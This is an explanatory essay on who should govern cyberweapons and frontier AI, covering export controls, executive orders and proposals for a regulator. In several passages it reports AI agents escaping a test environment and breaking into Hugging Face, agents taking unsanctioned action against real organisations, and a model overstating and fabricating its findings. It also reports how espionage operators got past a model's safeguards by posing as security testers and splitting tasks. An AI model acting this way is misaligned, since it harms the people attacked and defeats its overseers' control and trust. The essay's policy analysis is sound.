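# Who should set the rules for cyberweapons and powerful AI

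## Cyberweapons, powerful AI systems and the risks of each

A cyberweapon is software built to spy on, disrupt or damage computer systems for a military, intelligence or similar purpose. Lawyers, soldiers and engineers have never agreed on a stricter definition, and some would keep the word "weapon" for programs that cause physical harm. Companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models for general purposes such as writing and programming, but since 2025 some of these models have begun to do part of the same work as cyberweapons. They can find weaknesses in other people's computers and break in through them.

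Governments, companies and international bodies all claim a say in the rules for cyberweapons and powerful AI. Governments point to national security and their duty to protect the public. Companies own the AI models and know them best, and private firms also write and sell much of the code used to break into systems. International bodies point out that an attack launched in one country often does its damage in others. Which of them has the better claim depends largely on what the tools do and how they go wrong.

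### How a cyberweapon works

All large programs contain mistakes. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do something the owner has not permitted, and an exploit is code or a procedure that uses the flaw. Once a product's maker learns of a vulnerability, it can issue a correction, called a patch, and the exploit will fail on every machine where the patch is installed. A vulnerability the maker does not yet know about is called a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to fix it. A cyberweapon usually combines one or more exploits, which get it into a machine, with a payload, the part that steals or destroys.

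Stuxnet, which a Belarusian antivirus company reported in June 2010, shows how narrowly an attacker can aim a cyberweapon. Nicolas Falliere, Liam O Murchu and Eric Chien analyzed it in Symantec's *Stuxnet dossier*, published in February 2011. Stuxnet targeted programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run machinery in pipelines and power plants. Engineers program these controllers from Windows computers that often have no internet connection, so the attackers could not control Stuxnet remotely and had to build everything it needed into the program. It copied itself onto removable drives through one flaw in Windows and across local networks through another. Two further flaws gave it higher privileges on the machines it reached. Microsoft had patched none of the four, although a security magazine had published details of the network flaw in April 2009, about seventeen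 months before Microsoft fixed it. To avoid suspicion, the attackers signed their files with digital certificates belonging to two hardware companies.

Stuxnet searched each new machine for the Siemens software that engineers use to program the controllers. If it found the software, it compared the attached equipment with a stored description of its target. Symantec's *Stuxnet 0.5*, an analysis of an early version, describes that target as up to 18 cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges, each with 164 centrifuges in 15 stages. The figures match the published layout of Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant. Stuxnet counted the matching devices and injected its attack code only if the count passed a threshold. It then altered the instructions on the controllers and hid the changes from any engineer who inspected the code. Kim Zetter reports in *An Unprecedented Look at Stuxnet, the World's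 First Digital Weapon* that international inspectors at Natanz noticed in January 2010 that centrifuges were failing at an unprecedented rate. The inspectors could not explain why, and apparently neither could the Iranian technicians replacing the machines.

Stuxnet was expensive to develop. Symantec guessed that it took five to ten core developers perhaps six months, besides testers, managers and a replica of the industrial equipment on which to test the code. Although the program was built to attack specific equipment, it spread widely. By late September 2010 Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60 per cent of them in Iran, and had seen infected networks in more than 155 countries. It traced 12,000 of the infections to ten initial ones, in five organisations that all had a presence in Iran. On nearly all of the infected machines the payload never ran because the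 equipment did not match, but their owners still had to find and remove the program.

Attribution, or establishing who was behind a cyber operation, relies on technical traces, intelligence and motive, and it seldom produces the kind of proof a court would want. For example, journalists and researchers widely attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, but neither government has officially acknowledged responsibility.

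EternalBlue was an exploit for a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files across a network. It let an attacker run any program on a distant machine without the user clicking on anything. The US National Security Agency (NSA) held it for years without telling Microsoft about the flaw. Then a group that called itself the Shadow Brokers, whose members remain unidentified, obtained a collection of tools widely believed to be the agency's. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017, and the group published EternalBlue in April.

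Two attacks followed within three months. In May 2017 someone combined EternalBlue with ransomware, a program that scrambles a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for the key. The result, WannaCry, spread from machine to machine by itself and reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. British hospitals cancelled appointments and operations, and the UK health department later estimated the cost to the National Health Service at £92 million. Estimates of the worldwide loss range from hundreds of millions of dollars to about $4 billion. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

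NotPetya came in June. The attackers hid it in an update of accounting software that most Ukrainian businesses used, and it spread using EternalBlue and passwords it collected along the way. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying did not recover the data. It reached the global networks of multinational companies with offices in Ukraine, including the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The White House put the total damage at more than $10 billion, and Western governments attributed the attack to the Russian military.

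A patch had been available for two months when WannaCry struck and for more than three when NotPetya did, so a good part of the harm fell on organisations that had not installed it. Stuxnet and EternalBlue also differ in how useful they would have been to a thief. Stuxnet's payload was designed to wreck one particular plant and had little other use. EternalBlue worked against a large share of the world's unpatched Windows machines and could deliver any payload, which made it valuable to a spy agency and to anyone else who obtained it.

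### Frontier models and agents

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model produces useful text and code. Anyone with the weights and enough processing power, or compute, can run the model. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models that qualify change every few months. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) applies the term to systems such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. These are closed models, which users can access only through the developer's service or its licensed partners. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, and the developer cannot withdraw the copies.

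A model by itself answers a request and stops. An AI agent is a model set up to pursue a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. The software around the model runs each command the model writes, returns the result, and prompts the model for the next one until the task is done or a set limit is reached. Developers use safeguards (training, filters and monitoring) to try to stop harmful uses of their models.

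AI became relevant to cyberweapons when models became skilled at programming. A model that can understand a large program well enough to repair it can also find the flaw to exploit, and an agent can try an exploit, study the error message and try again. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that until 2025, the known criminal and espionage uses of language models were mostly clerical: improving fraudulent emails, translating, researching targets and writing malicious code faster. That changed with a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and made public two months later.

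Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They told the model that they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences, which is common and legitimate work. They also split the attack into small technical tasks that each looked innocent on their own.

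A person chose the target. The model then mapped the target's network, looked for weaknesses, wrote an exploit and confirmed that it worked. A person reviewed the findings and approved the break-in. In Anthropic's example, this stage took the model one to four hours and a human operator two to ten minutes. The model then used stolen passwords it found inside to reach more machines, and it sorted the data it extracted by intelligence value. In another example, the model took two to six hours to copy and sort a database, and the operator took five to twenty minutes to approve what should leave the network. Anthropic estimates from the volume and timing of requests that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

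Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. The model's output often overstated its findings and was sometimes fabricated. It included passwords that did not work and public information presented as a discovery. The operators had to check everything, which used up some of the time they had saved. The campaign also needed no new weapons, since the framework ran mostly on freely available tools that professional testers use.

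Nearly everything outsiders know about this campaign comes from Anthropic, which is a reason for caution. The company saw only the traffic to its own model, and its published account doesn't identify the victims or include technical traces that other investigators could use to check it. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that AI developers have a commercial interest in announcing how dangerous their products are, because they need to raise enormous sums. But a company intent on advertising probably would not have reported that its model invented results, or that spies used a cover story to get past the model's safeguards.

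### A simulated attack in 32 steps

Controlled tests can check some of what an incident report cannot. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about twenty computers in four sub-networks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the agent starts inside the network without any passwords and has to find weaknesses, steal credentials and move from machine to machine until it reaches a protected database. The route has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

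No model completed the route until April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model had done so in three of ten attempts. A month later, after receiving a newer version of the model, AISI published higher figures in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* By July, four publicly released closed models had completed the route, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which AISI wrote with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

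| Closed model | Complete runs out of ten | Average steps out of 32 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 16 | AISI, April 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 | 22 | AISI, April 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2, then 3 in a later report | not stated | The Decoder; AISI, May 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 | not stated | AISI, May 2026 |
| The strongest released models (not named) | 6 and 7 | 28.5 | UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 |

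At least one open-weight model has also completed the first network, in one of ten attempts. The newer version of Mythos Preview completed a second, harder network, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, which the earlier version never completed.

Ten attempts are a small sample. By the usual statistical standard, three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 per cent, and six in ten with about 26 to 88 per cent, so the ranking of any two neighbours in the table is uncertain. It is much clearer that models are improving. On a separate set of shorter tasks, AISI measures how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete four times out of five. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

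The conditions of the network test favored the attacking agent. The network had no defenders watching for intruders and no defensive software, and the agent was not penalized for setting off alarms. The builders deliberately included a workable route into the network and gave the agent its initial access. The two institutes also switched off the safeguards on the American closed models to measure their maximum capability, so an ordinary customer would not get the same performance. AISI concludes that such a model can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone has let it in, but declines to say whether it could beat a well-defended one. Weakly defended networks are common, as the WannaCry attack showed.

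### The break-in at Hugging Face

An agent left the test environment in July 2026 and attacked a real company, Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced on 16 July that an autonomous system of AI agents had entered part of the company's infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. It had detected and analysed the attack largely with its own AI, but it did not say whose agents were responsible.

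On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own models, under evaluation. It later explained in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had been testing the models' cyber abilities with reduced safeguards, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models got round those controls, compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and went on to Hugging Face. The main driver was an unreleased research model.

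Much of the press wrote that the AI had "gone rogue". Woodward and Rogoyski object to the phrase because it shifts blame from people to software. OpenAI staff had chosen to lower the safeguards and had relied on isolation that failed. In their view, the models followed their instructions to find complex paths through computer systems, and nobody had enforced a boundary. OpenAI instead describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

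The two accounts can both be right. No person at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so the agents exceeded their task, but the company had reason to expect something like it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) uses OpenAI's technical report to show that the company had missed, or failed to act on, several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of test environments. Outsiders have only partly examined that failure. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, for an independent analysis, but according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), it limited them to the events of 7 to 13 July. For the earlier weeks, when the warning signs appeared, the public has to rely on what OpenAI chose to disclose.

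### The risks of cyberweapons

EternalBlue made the danger of leaks famous. A government that keeps a vulnerability secret so it can use it leaves its own citizens' computers open to the same attack, and bets that nobody else will find or steal the exploit. Defenders reply that intelligence work requires some secret access, and that the NSA's tools produced information for years before they were stolen. The bet is still odd, because the agency gets the benefits while strangers suffer most of the losses. Unlike the owner of a stolen missile, the owner of a stolen exploit still has it and may not notice the theft, and the thief can make unlimited copies.

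A cyberweapon can affect bystanders even if it is never leaked. Stuxnet spread far beyond its target because its makers needed it to copy itself to reach machines that were not online. It did little damage because it checked what equipment it was on before acting. NotPetya's makers built in no such safeguard, and their attack on Ukraine also cost companies around the world money. How widely a cyberweapon spreads and how selectively it does damage are separate design choices.

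Mistaken attribution matters most when a government is deciding whether to strike back. Code contains few reliable signs of who owns it, and once a tool has leaked, finding it on a network is very weak evidence of who put it there. Attackers also plant false evidence. The malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained traces that pointed to North Korea, but the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. A government that had retaliated in the first week could have hit the wrong country. Even correct attribution can lead to a cycle of retaliation. Iranian hackers attacked American banks in the years after Stuxnet, and many observers saw the attacks as a response to it. No exchange of this kind has yet grown into open war, which suggests that governments treat most cyber operations as less than an armed attack,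 though they have had only a few serious cases to learn from.

Surveillance of critics differs from spillover and leakage because the tool works as intended and hits only the person its user chose. A phone holds its owner's messages, movements and contacts, and its microphone can be used to listen to a room. Governments have used intrusion software, often commercial spyware bought from private firms, against journalists, lawyers and political opponents. More precise targeting would reduce spillover and more secure storage would reduce leakage, but neither would protect these victims.

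### The risks of powerful AI

The scarcity of skilled attackers has protected many poorly defended organisations. A capable model weakens that protection. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a March 2026 finding by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that a full attempt at a simulated attack on a company network cost about £65 in model fees. At that price, an attacker can afford to fail many times. Anthropic concludes from the 2025 campaign that groups with less experience and money could now mount attacks on the same scale.

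That conclusion goes somewhat further than the case supports. The group was well resourced and state-backed, its people built the framework and checked the results, and most of its intrusions failed. Woodward and Rogoyski add that the AI-run campaigns seen so far exploited familiar gaps such as unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services. The model lets attackers try more of these existing gaps, which is still a risk for a hospital or town council that has many of them. The 2026 test results also come from considerably stronger models than the one the spies used.

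The second danger, that an agent exceeds its instructions, does not require a malicious person. Hugging Face is the best-known case, but AISI also found, during a routine comparison of two simulated networks, that agents it was testing had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. An agent that searches for any route to a goal will sometimes find one that its operator did not think to forbid, and a more capable agent can use more such routes. Woodward and Rogoyski treat this mainly as a failure of containment, which any careful organisation can improve without owning a frontier model. They are right that better isolation would have stopped the July break-in. But both incidents happened to institutions that test dangerous capabilities professionally, which suggests that less experienced users will manage worse.

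The last danger is that a few companies and governments will control the power these systems give. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the United States and China control about ninety per cent of the world's frontier computing power, and they report that a developer must spend 2 to 3.5 times as much each year as the year before to keep pace with the best models. Few firms, and almost no countries besides these two, can afford that. Whoever controls the models can decide who else may use them for defence. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before supplying its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, and businesses and public bodies in allied countries lost access without warning.

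Reducing this danger tends to worsen the other two. Spreading capable models widely leaves any one firm or government with less control, but it also makes weak attackers more capable and gives agents to people who may contain them badly. Tight restriction has the opposite effects. Much of the disagreement over who should set the rules comes from differences in which of these dangers people fear most.

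### What a rule can govern

Whoever makes the rules, there are four things that they can regulate.

Rule-makers can decide **who may build** the capability. This is hard to enforce against cyberweapons because a handful of developers can write one, as the estimate for Stuxnet suggests, in an office that looks like any other. Training a frontier model takes data centres that draw as much electricity as a town, so inspectors can find them, at least for as long as the leading models need data centres that large.

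Rule-makers can decide **who may have access** once the capability exists. For a secret exploit, this covers how an agency guards it and when the agency must tell the manufacturer. For an AI model, it covers whether to publish the weights and whether to use restricted release, in which only approved users get the model or its full cyber abilities. Export controls, which require a government licence before listed goods, software or technology reach foreign persons or places, apply to both. Access rules have to work before a capability becomes public, because access can't be controlled afterwards, as was the case once the Shadow Brokers had published EternalBlue.

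Rule-makers can decide **who may use** the capability **and against whom**. A law may let the police break into a suspect's phone with a judge's warrant and forbid everyone else to do it. States may also agree on a norm, a standard of conduct that is politically accepted but not legally binding, such as leaving one another's hospitals alone in peacetime. The great advantage of such rules is that they do not require anyone to keep a technology secret. But they depend on attribution, because a state that can plausibly deny an attack has little to fear from breaking the rule. They also assume a user who can be told the rule and held responsible for following it, but in July 2026 the agents chose a target that no person had picked.

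Finally, they can decide **who pays for the harm**. After NotPetya, the victims mostly paid. Merck's insurers refused its claim, arguing that the attack was an act of war. New Jersey judges sided with Merck, but the company spent years in court before the parties settled. Neither the attackers nor the agency that had kept the vulnerability secret compensated anyone. Making whoever built, lost or released a tool pay for the harm would give them a reason to take care even when no one is inspecting them. Such a rule would need a defendant within a court's reach, and a court can reach an AI company with an office and a bank account more easily than a foreign intelligence service.

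## The case for control by government order

The fastest way to make a rule about a dangerous technology is by order of the executive, meaning a president or prime minister and the departments under them. An order needs no vote, and officials can keep its details secret. In 2026 the United States government tried to control frontier models this way, through orders and through agreements it negotiated directly with the developers.

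Officials who defend control by government order argue that if a model can break into the computers that run a power grid, deciding who may use it is a matter of national security, much like deciding who may buy a missile. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, took this position in a television interview on 30 September. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* quotes him as calling the technology "a national security issue" and rejecting a pause in its development, because other countries would carry on without the United States.

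Supporters of control by government order argue that only the executive knows enough and can act quickly enough to set the rules. Its spy agencies may know which foreign groups want a powerful AI model and which networks those groups have already entered. A company sees little beyond its own customers. It also loses money for every week it holds back a finished product, which gives it a reason to judge the danger small. A legislature may understand the danger and still need years to pass a law, while new frontier models appear every few months.

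Even Anthropic, which received the harshest order so far, accepts part of this argument. S&P Global (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the government should "have the ability to block unsafe deployments". The company added that a statute should set out a transparent and fair process for this, based on technical facts.

### The June 2026 directive

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and a closely related model, Mythos 5, only to trusted partners. Fable 5 had extra safeguards, including limits on what it would discuss about cybersecurity. Three days later, the company received a directive from the Commerce Department, according to Chow (2026) in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*.

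Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had signed the letter. It required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which draws on a copy that Bloomberg saw. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not quickly sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

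Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Press reports summarised in the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gave a more specific trigger: another American company had told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards, which let them use the model to find zero-days and write exploits. The two explanations are compatible, since a foreign spy could use the same method. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models shared them.

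Anthropic's technical staff went to the Commerce Department on 15 June to negotiate. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let certain "trusted partners" and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reports more than 100 partners, all American companies, agencies and other institutions. Anthropic's foreign staff could also work on the model again. Fable 5, the model ordinary customers had been using, stayed under the licence rule.

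A third letter, dated 30 June, withdrew the controls on both models. They had lasted 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Lutnick attributed the withdrawal to a new evaluation of the risk that the models would end up in the wrong hands. The clearest public evidence of what the government received in return is one sentence in the letter of 26 June, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes. Lutnick wrote, without elaborating, that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models.

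### Why using export law was new

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main American law on exports of civilian goods and technology that also have military uses. Most controls under the Act are public rules that apply to every exporter. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, can also tell a single company privately, in an "is-informed" letter, that a particular transaction now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to American firms that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

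The letter to Anthropic cited two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China, Russia and Venezuela.

Neither power clearly covered a running AI service. Fable 5 is a closed model, so customers receive its answers but not the model itself. Mayer Brown notes that BIS told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology or source code, was not an export. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought BIS lacked it.

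Users inside the United States raised another problem. Export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the country as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, argues that answering a prompt does not release controlled technology, because the user never sees the model's weights, design or source code.

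The government would probably answer by pointing to distillation, in which someone puts a huge number of questions to a model and uses the answers to train another one. Anthropic has complained that foreign developers copy its models this way, so the danger is real. The essay replies that a determined engineer can also work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the rules on deemed exports expressly exclude finished programs. Distillation also requires systematic questioning on a large scale, which a company can look for without banning every foreigner who wants help with ordinary tasks.

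The order's scope also fitted its legal basis poorly. The department used a power aimed at military intelligence in a few named countries to restrict Canadians, Germans and Japanese. Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. The department withdrew the controls a week later, so the court had no order in force to strike down.

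### Review before release

Ten days before Lutnick's first letter, President Trump signed an order meant to settle such questions before a model came out. He had postponed an earlier signing because he worried that a similar policy would weaken America's lead, Newsday (2026) reports. A draft had asked developers for 90 days of access to their models. The final version asks for up to 30, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

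Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the NSA, the agency that lost EternalBlue, decides what test result makes a model a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, and choose those partners together with officials. The order sets no further waiting period before the public release.

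The order also deals with defence. The Treasury must form a clearinghouse, with industry's voluntary help, to find and confirm vulnerabilities and coordinate patches. The Department of Homeland Security must make it easier for local organisations such as rural hospitals and community banks to get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate.

The framework is formally voluntary, unlike a licensing system, in which a company has to apply, an agency can refuse, and selling without approval is an offence. A developer that ignores the framework breaks no rule, and the order states that its section on frontier models authorises no mandatory licence, clearance or permit.

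The order still leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact, including the export powers that Lutnick used ten days later. At a congressional hearing in July, Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the path in the order. Mondaq's legal analysis *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* had already predicted that taking part might prove close to mandatory, because a developer that stayed out would risk its reputation and invite scrutiny on national security grounds.

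In an early example, OpenAI made a limited release of a new model on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter. Mayer Brown describes an announcement that day by a developer it does not name. The developer said it had shown the government what its new models could do and, at the government's request, was releasing them first to a small group whose names it had shared with officials. It called this a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process.

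For the largest developers, the arrangement works much like a licence, but it lacks the protections that a good licensing law would give them. The benchmark is secret, officials don't have to give reasons, and the order creates no rights enforceable in court. Officials completed the framework by 1 August and briefed selected companies on it, but the White House would not comment on whether it would publish the document, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Twenty-eight organisations from across the political spectrum wrote to Trump on 9 September asking him to release it. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) concedes that some passages may have to stay secret, but argues that a framework only the biggest companies have read puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage.

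The review also covers less than its name suggests. It tests only cyber ability, and it applies when a developer is about to release a model. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, driven mainly by a model that OpenAI had not released. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that regulators generally look closely at the terms of release but not closely enough at how organisations run and contain the models they already have.

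### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

After the summer's break-ins, the administration turned from release to the companies' conduct. On 29 September, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term he now prefers to "artificial intelligence". El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* lists the executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Elon Musk of xAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI.

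The companies agreed to let independent auditors assess whether their systems work as the designers intended. They also promised to work to ensure that their AI tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the copy of the agreement that Trump posted, quoted in Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Trump called these commitments morally binding, but they appear to have no legal force, and he has presented them as industry self-regulation.

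Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Clayton that reports to the president and his chief of staff. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The Force has 120 days to examine the risks and existing laws and recommend a response, so its report is due in February 2027.

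Clayton has described a tougher role for the Force. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports his view that the public wants the government to be "the cop on the beat" and that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website. His example was Anthropic, whose agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. Clayton said officials had immediately told the company to help the affected organisations repair their systems, and the Force was considering whether to make reporting such incidents compulsory.

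A police officer has laws to enforce, but when Trump announced the Force, El Cronista found nothing that gave it a role in enforcing even the Accord. Clayton responds that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws already cover much of the harm that AI can do. Ferguson's commission enforces consumer-protection law, so the Force has more power than it appears to have from its charter. But those laws mostly apply after the damage is done, and the national security argument for executive control depends on stopping an attack before it happens.

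The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when members of the Force met the signatories. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the schedule from a White House statement. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and to announce a process for checking that models do not enter other systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and it "will aim" to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance.

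Outside auditors could regularly check what models do inside the company, which neither the June letter nor the pre-release review provides for. How much this would add depends on details that were still open in early December. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that the companies have a date for hiring an auditor but none for finishing an audit, and that they face no penalty for missing a deadline. Each company also picks its own auditor. Banks and listed companies choose their own accountants too, but the law specifies what their audits must contain and punishes false ones.

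### Objections and the government's replies

Most critics of the June directive accept that a government may sometimes have to stop a release, but they object to how the government did it here. Lutnick published no criteria, and his letter did not explain which military uses the models made possible. A rival developer could not have told from the letter what its own model would have to do to be treated the same way. Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), sent six days after the directive, warned that an action against one company's models raised questions for the whole American industry. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in July that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to single companies.

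Secrecy also makes the episode hard to judge afterwards. The public record is consistent with Anthropic having repaired a serious fault within 18 days, which would mean the order worked quickly, but also with officials having overrated a small fault and then backed down.

Kessler replied that more regulation does not mean more national security, though he expects further rules on frontier releases. A detailed public list of forbidden abilities might help an adversary decide what to look for. That is a decent reason for the government to keep the test itself secret, but not to hide the procedure, the deadlines or the grounds for appeal.

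A second criticism is that the executive may not have the superior knowledge it claims. The Wall Street Journal reported that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had raised concerns with the White House before the letter went out. If that is true, the government learned of the danger from a company. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny the report, but he insisted that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own assessment of the risks. He credited that kind of work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which does test frontier models. But he also confirmed that the letter had no interagency review, because the law does not require one for an is-informed letter. An ordinary export licence also goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments. The best argument for executive control is that the government can pool what all its agencies know,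 but in June it skipped the usual procedure for doing so.

The directive also drew an odd line by dividing users by nationality. If anyone could get round the safeguards, an American criminal could do so as easily as a foreign one, and a foreign spy could open an account under an American name. Lutnick used nationality because he was relying on export law, which deals with foreigners. Mayer Brown thinks the department faced what it saw as a serious threat and used the tools it had. That is a fair defence of an emergency measure, and also an argument for giving the government a better tool, which several members of Congress want to do by statute.

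The first letter did not exempt allies, and the partners in the second were American. Hospitals and power companies in allied countries that had used the models for defence therefore had to wait until 30 June, although the stated fear was about China and Russia. The government did not explain why an order aimed at hostile intelligence services had to include friendly ones.

Some also suspect that the administration was punishing Anthropic. The Department of War had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in February, and Just Security reports speculation that the June order continued that dispute. OpenAI's limited release on 26 June is some evidence against this, since it shows that officials were pressing another leading developer too. But they only made a request of OpenAI, whereas they threatened Anthropic with prosecution. Without published criteria, nobody can check whether they treated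 the companies differently because of their models or for political reasons.

Officials who have discretion to act can also choose not to. Kessler's bureau had not added any names to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest such gap since 2008, according to figures S&P Global cites from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. At the same hearing, Bill Huizenga, a Republican, asked Kessler why the bureau had done nothing about a list of high-risk sectors that four committee chairmen had sent it the previous autumn.

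The government could meet several of these objections and still act quickly. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS identify the technical features that concern it and publish a control covering every model that has them. Export law's existing temporary category for new technologies would suit this purpose. Just Security proposes public guidance explaining the nature of the threat and what a company must do to end an order. Either change would bind officials as well as companies, because a developer could cite the published rule to argue that its model fell outside it.

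## The case for a regulator created by law

A published export control would bind the officials who wrote it, but a later secretary could withdraw it as quickly as Lutnick withdrew his letters. An act of Congress lasts longer. People who want Congress to create a regulator for frontier models argue that power over the models should rest on published standards, a standing body of experts to apply them, and courts that can overrule the experts.

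Aviation and medicine already work this way. An aircraft maker must show the Federal Aviation Administration that a new design meets published safety rules before an airline can fly it. A drug company must give the Food and Drug Administration evidence from trials before it can sell a medicine. Both companies can read the requirements years in advance, and both can go to court if the agency ignores its own rules.

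The June directive shows why this view gives courts such a large role. Most American agencies have to publish a proposed rule, answer comments on it and give reasons that a judge can examine. Congress exempted most export decisions from those duties in the Export Control Reform Act. Lutnick could therefore act by private letter, and a customer that sued had to argue that he had exceeded the statute, because showing that his reasons were poor would not have been enough.

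Advocates of a regulator also distrust voluntary promises. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, asked the Senate to let the government, not the AI companies, set binding safety standards. They argued that when transparency is voluntary, companies disclose only what they choose to. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, California senator Adam Schiff (2026) welcomes the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies but wants a law requiring every company to accept them.

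### Three bills in Congress

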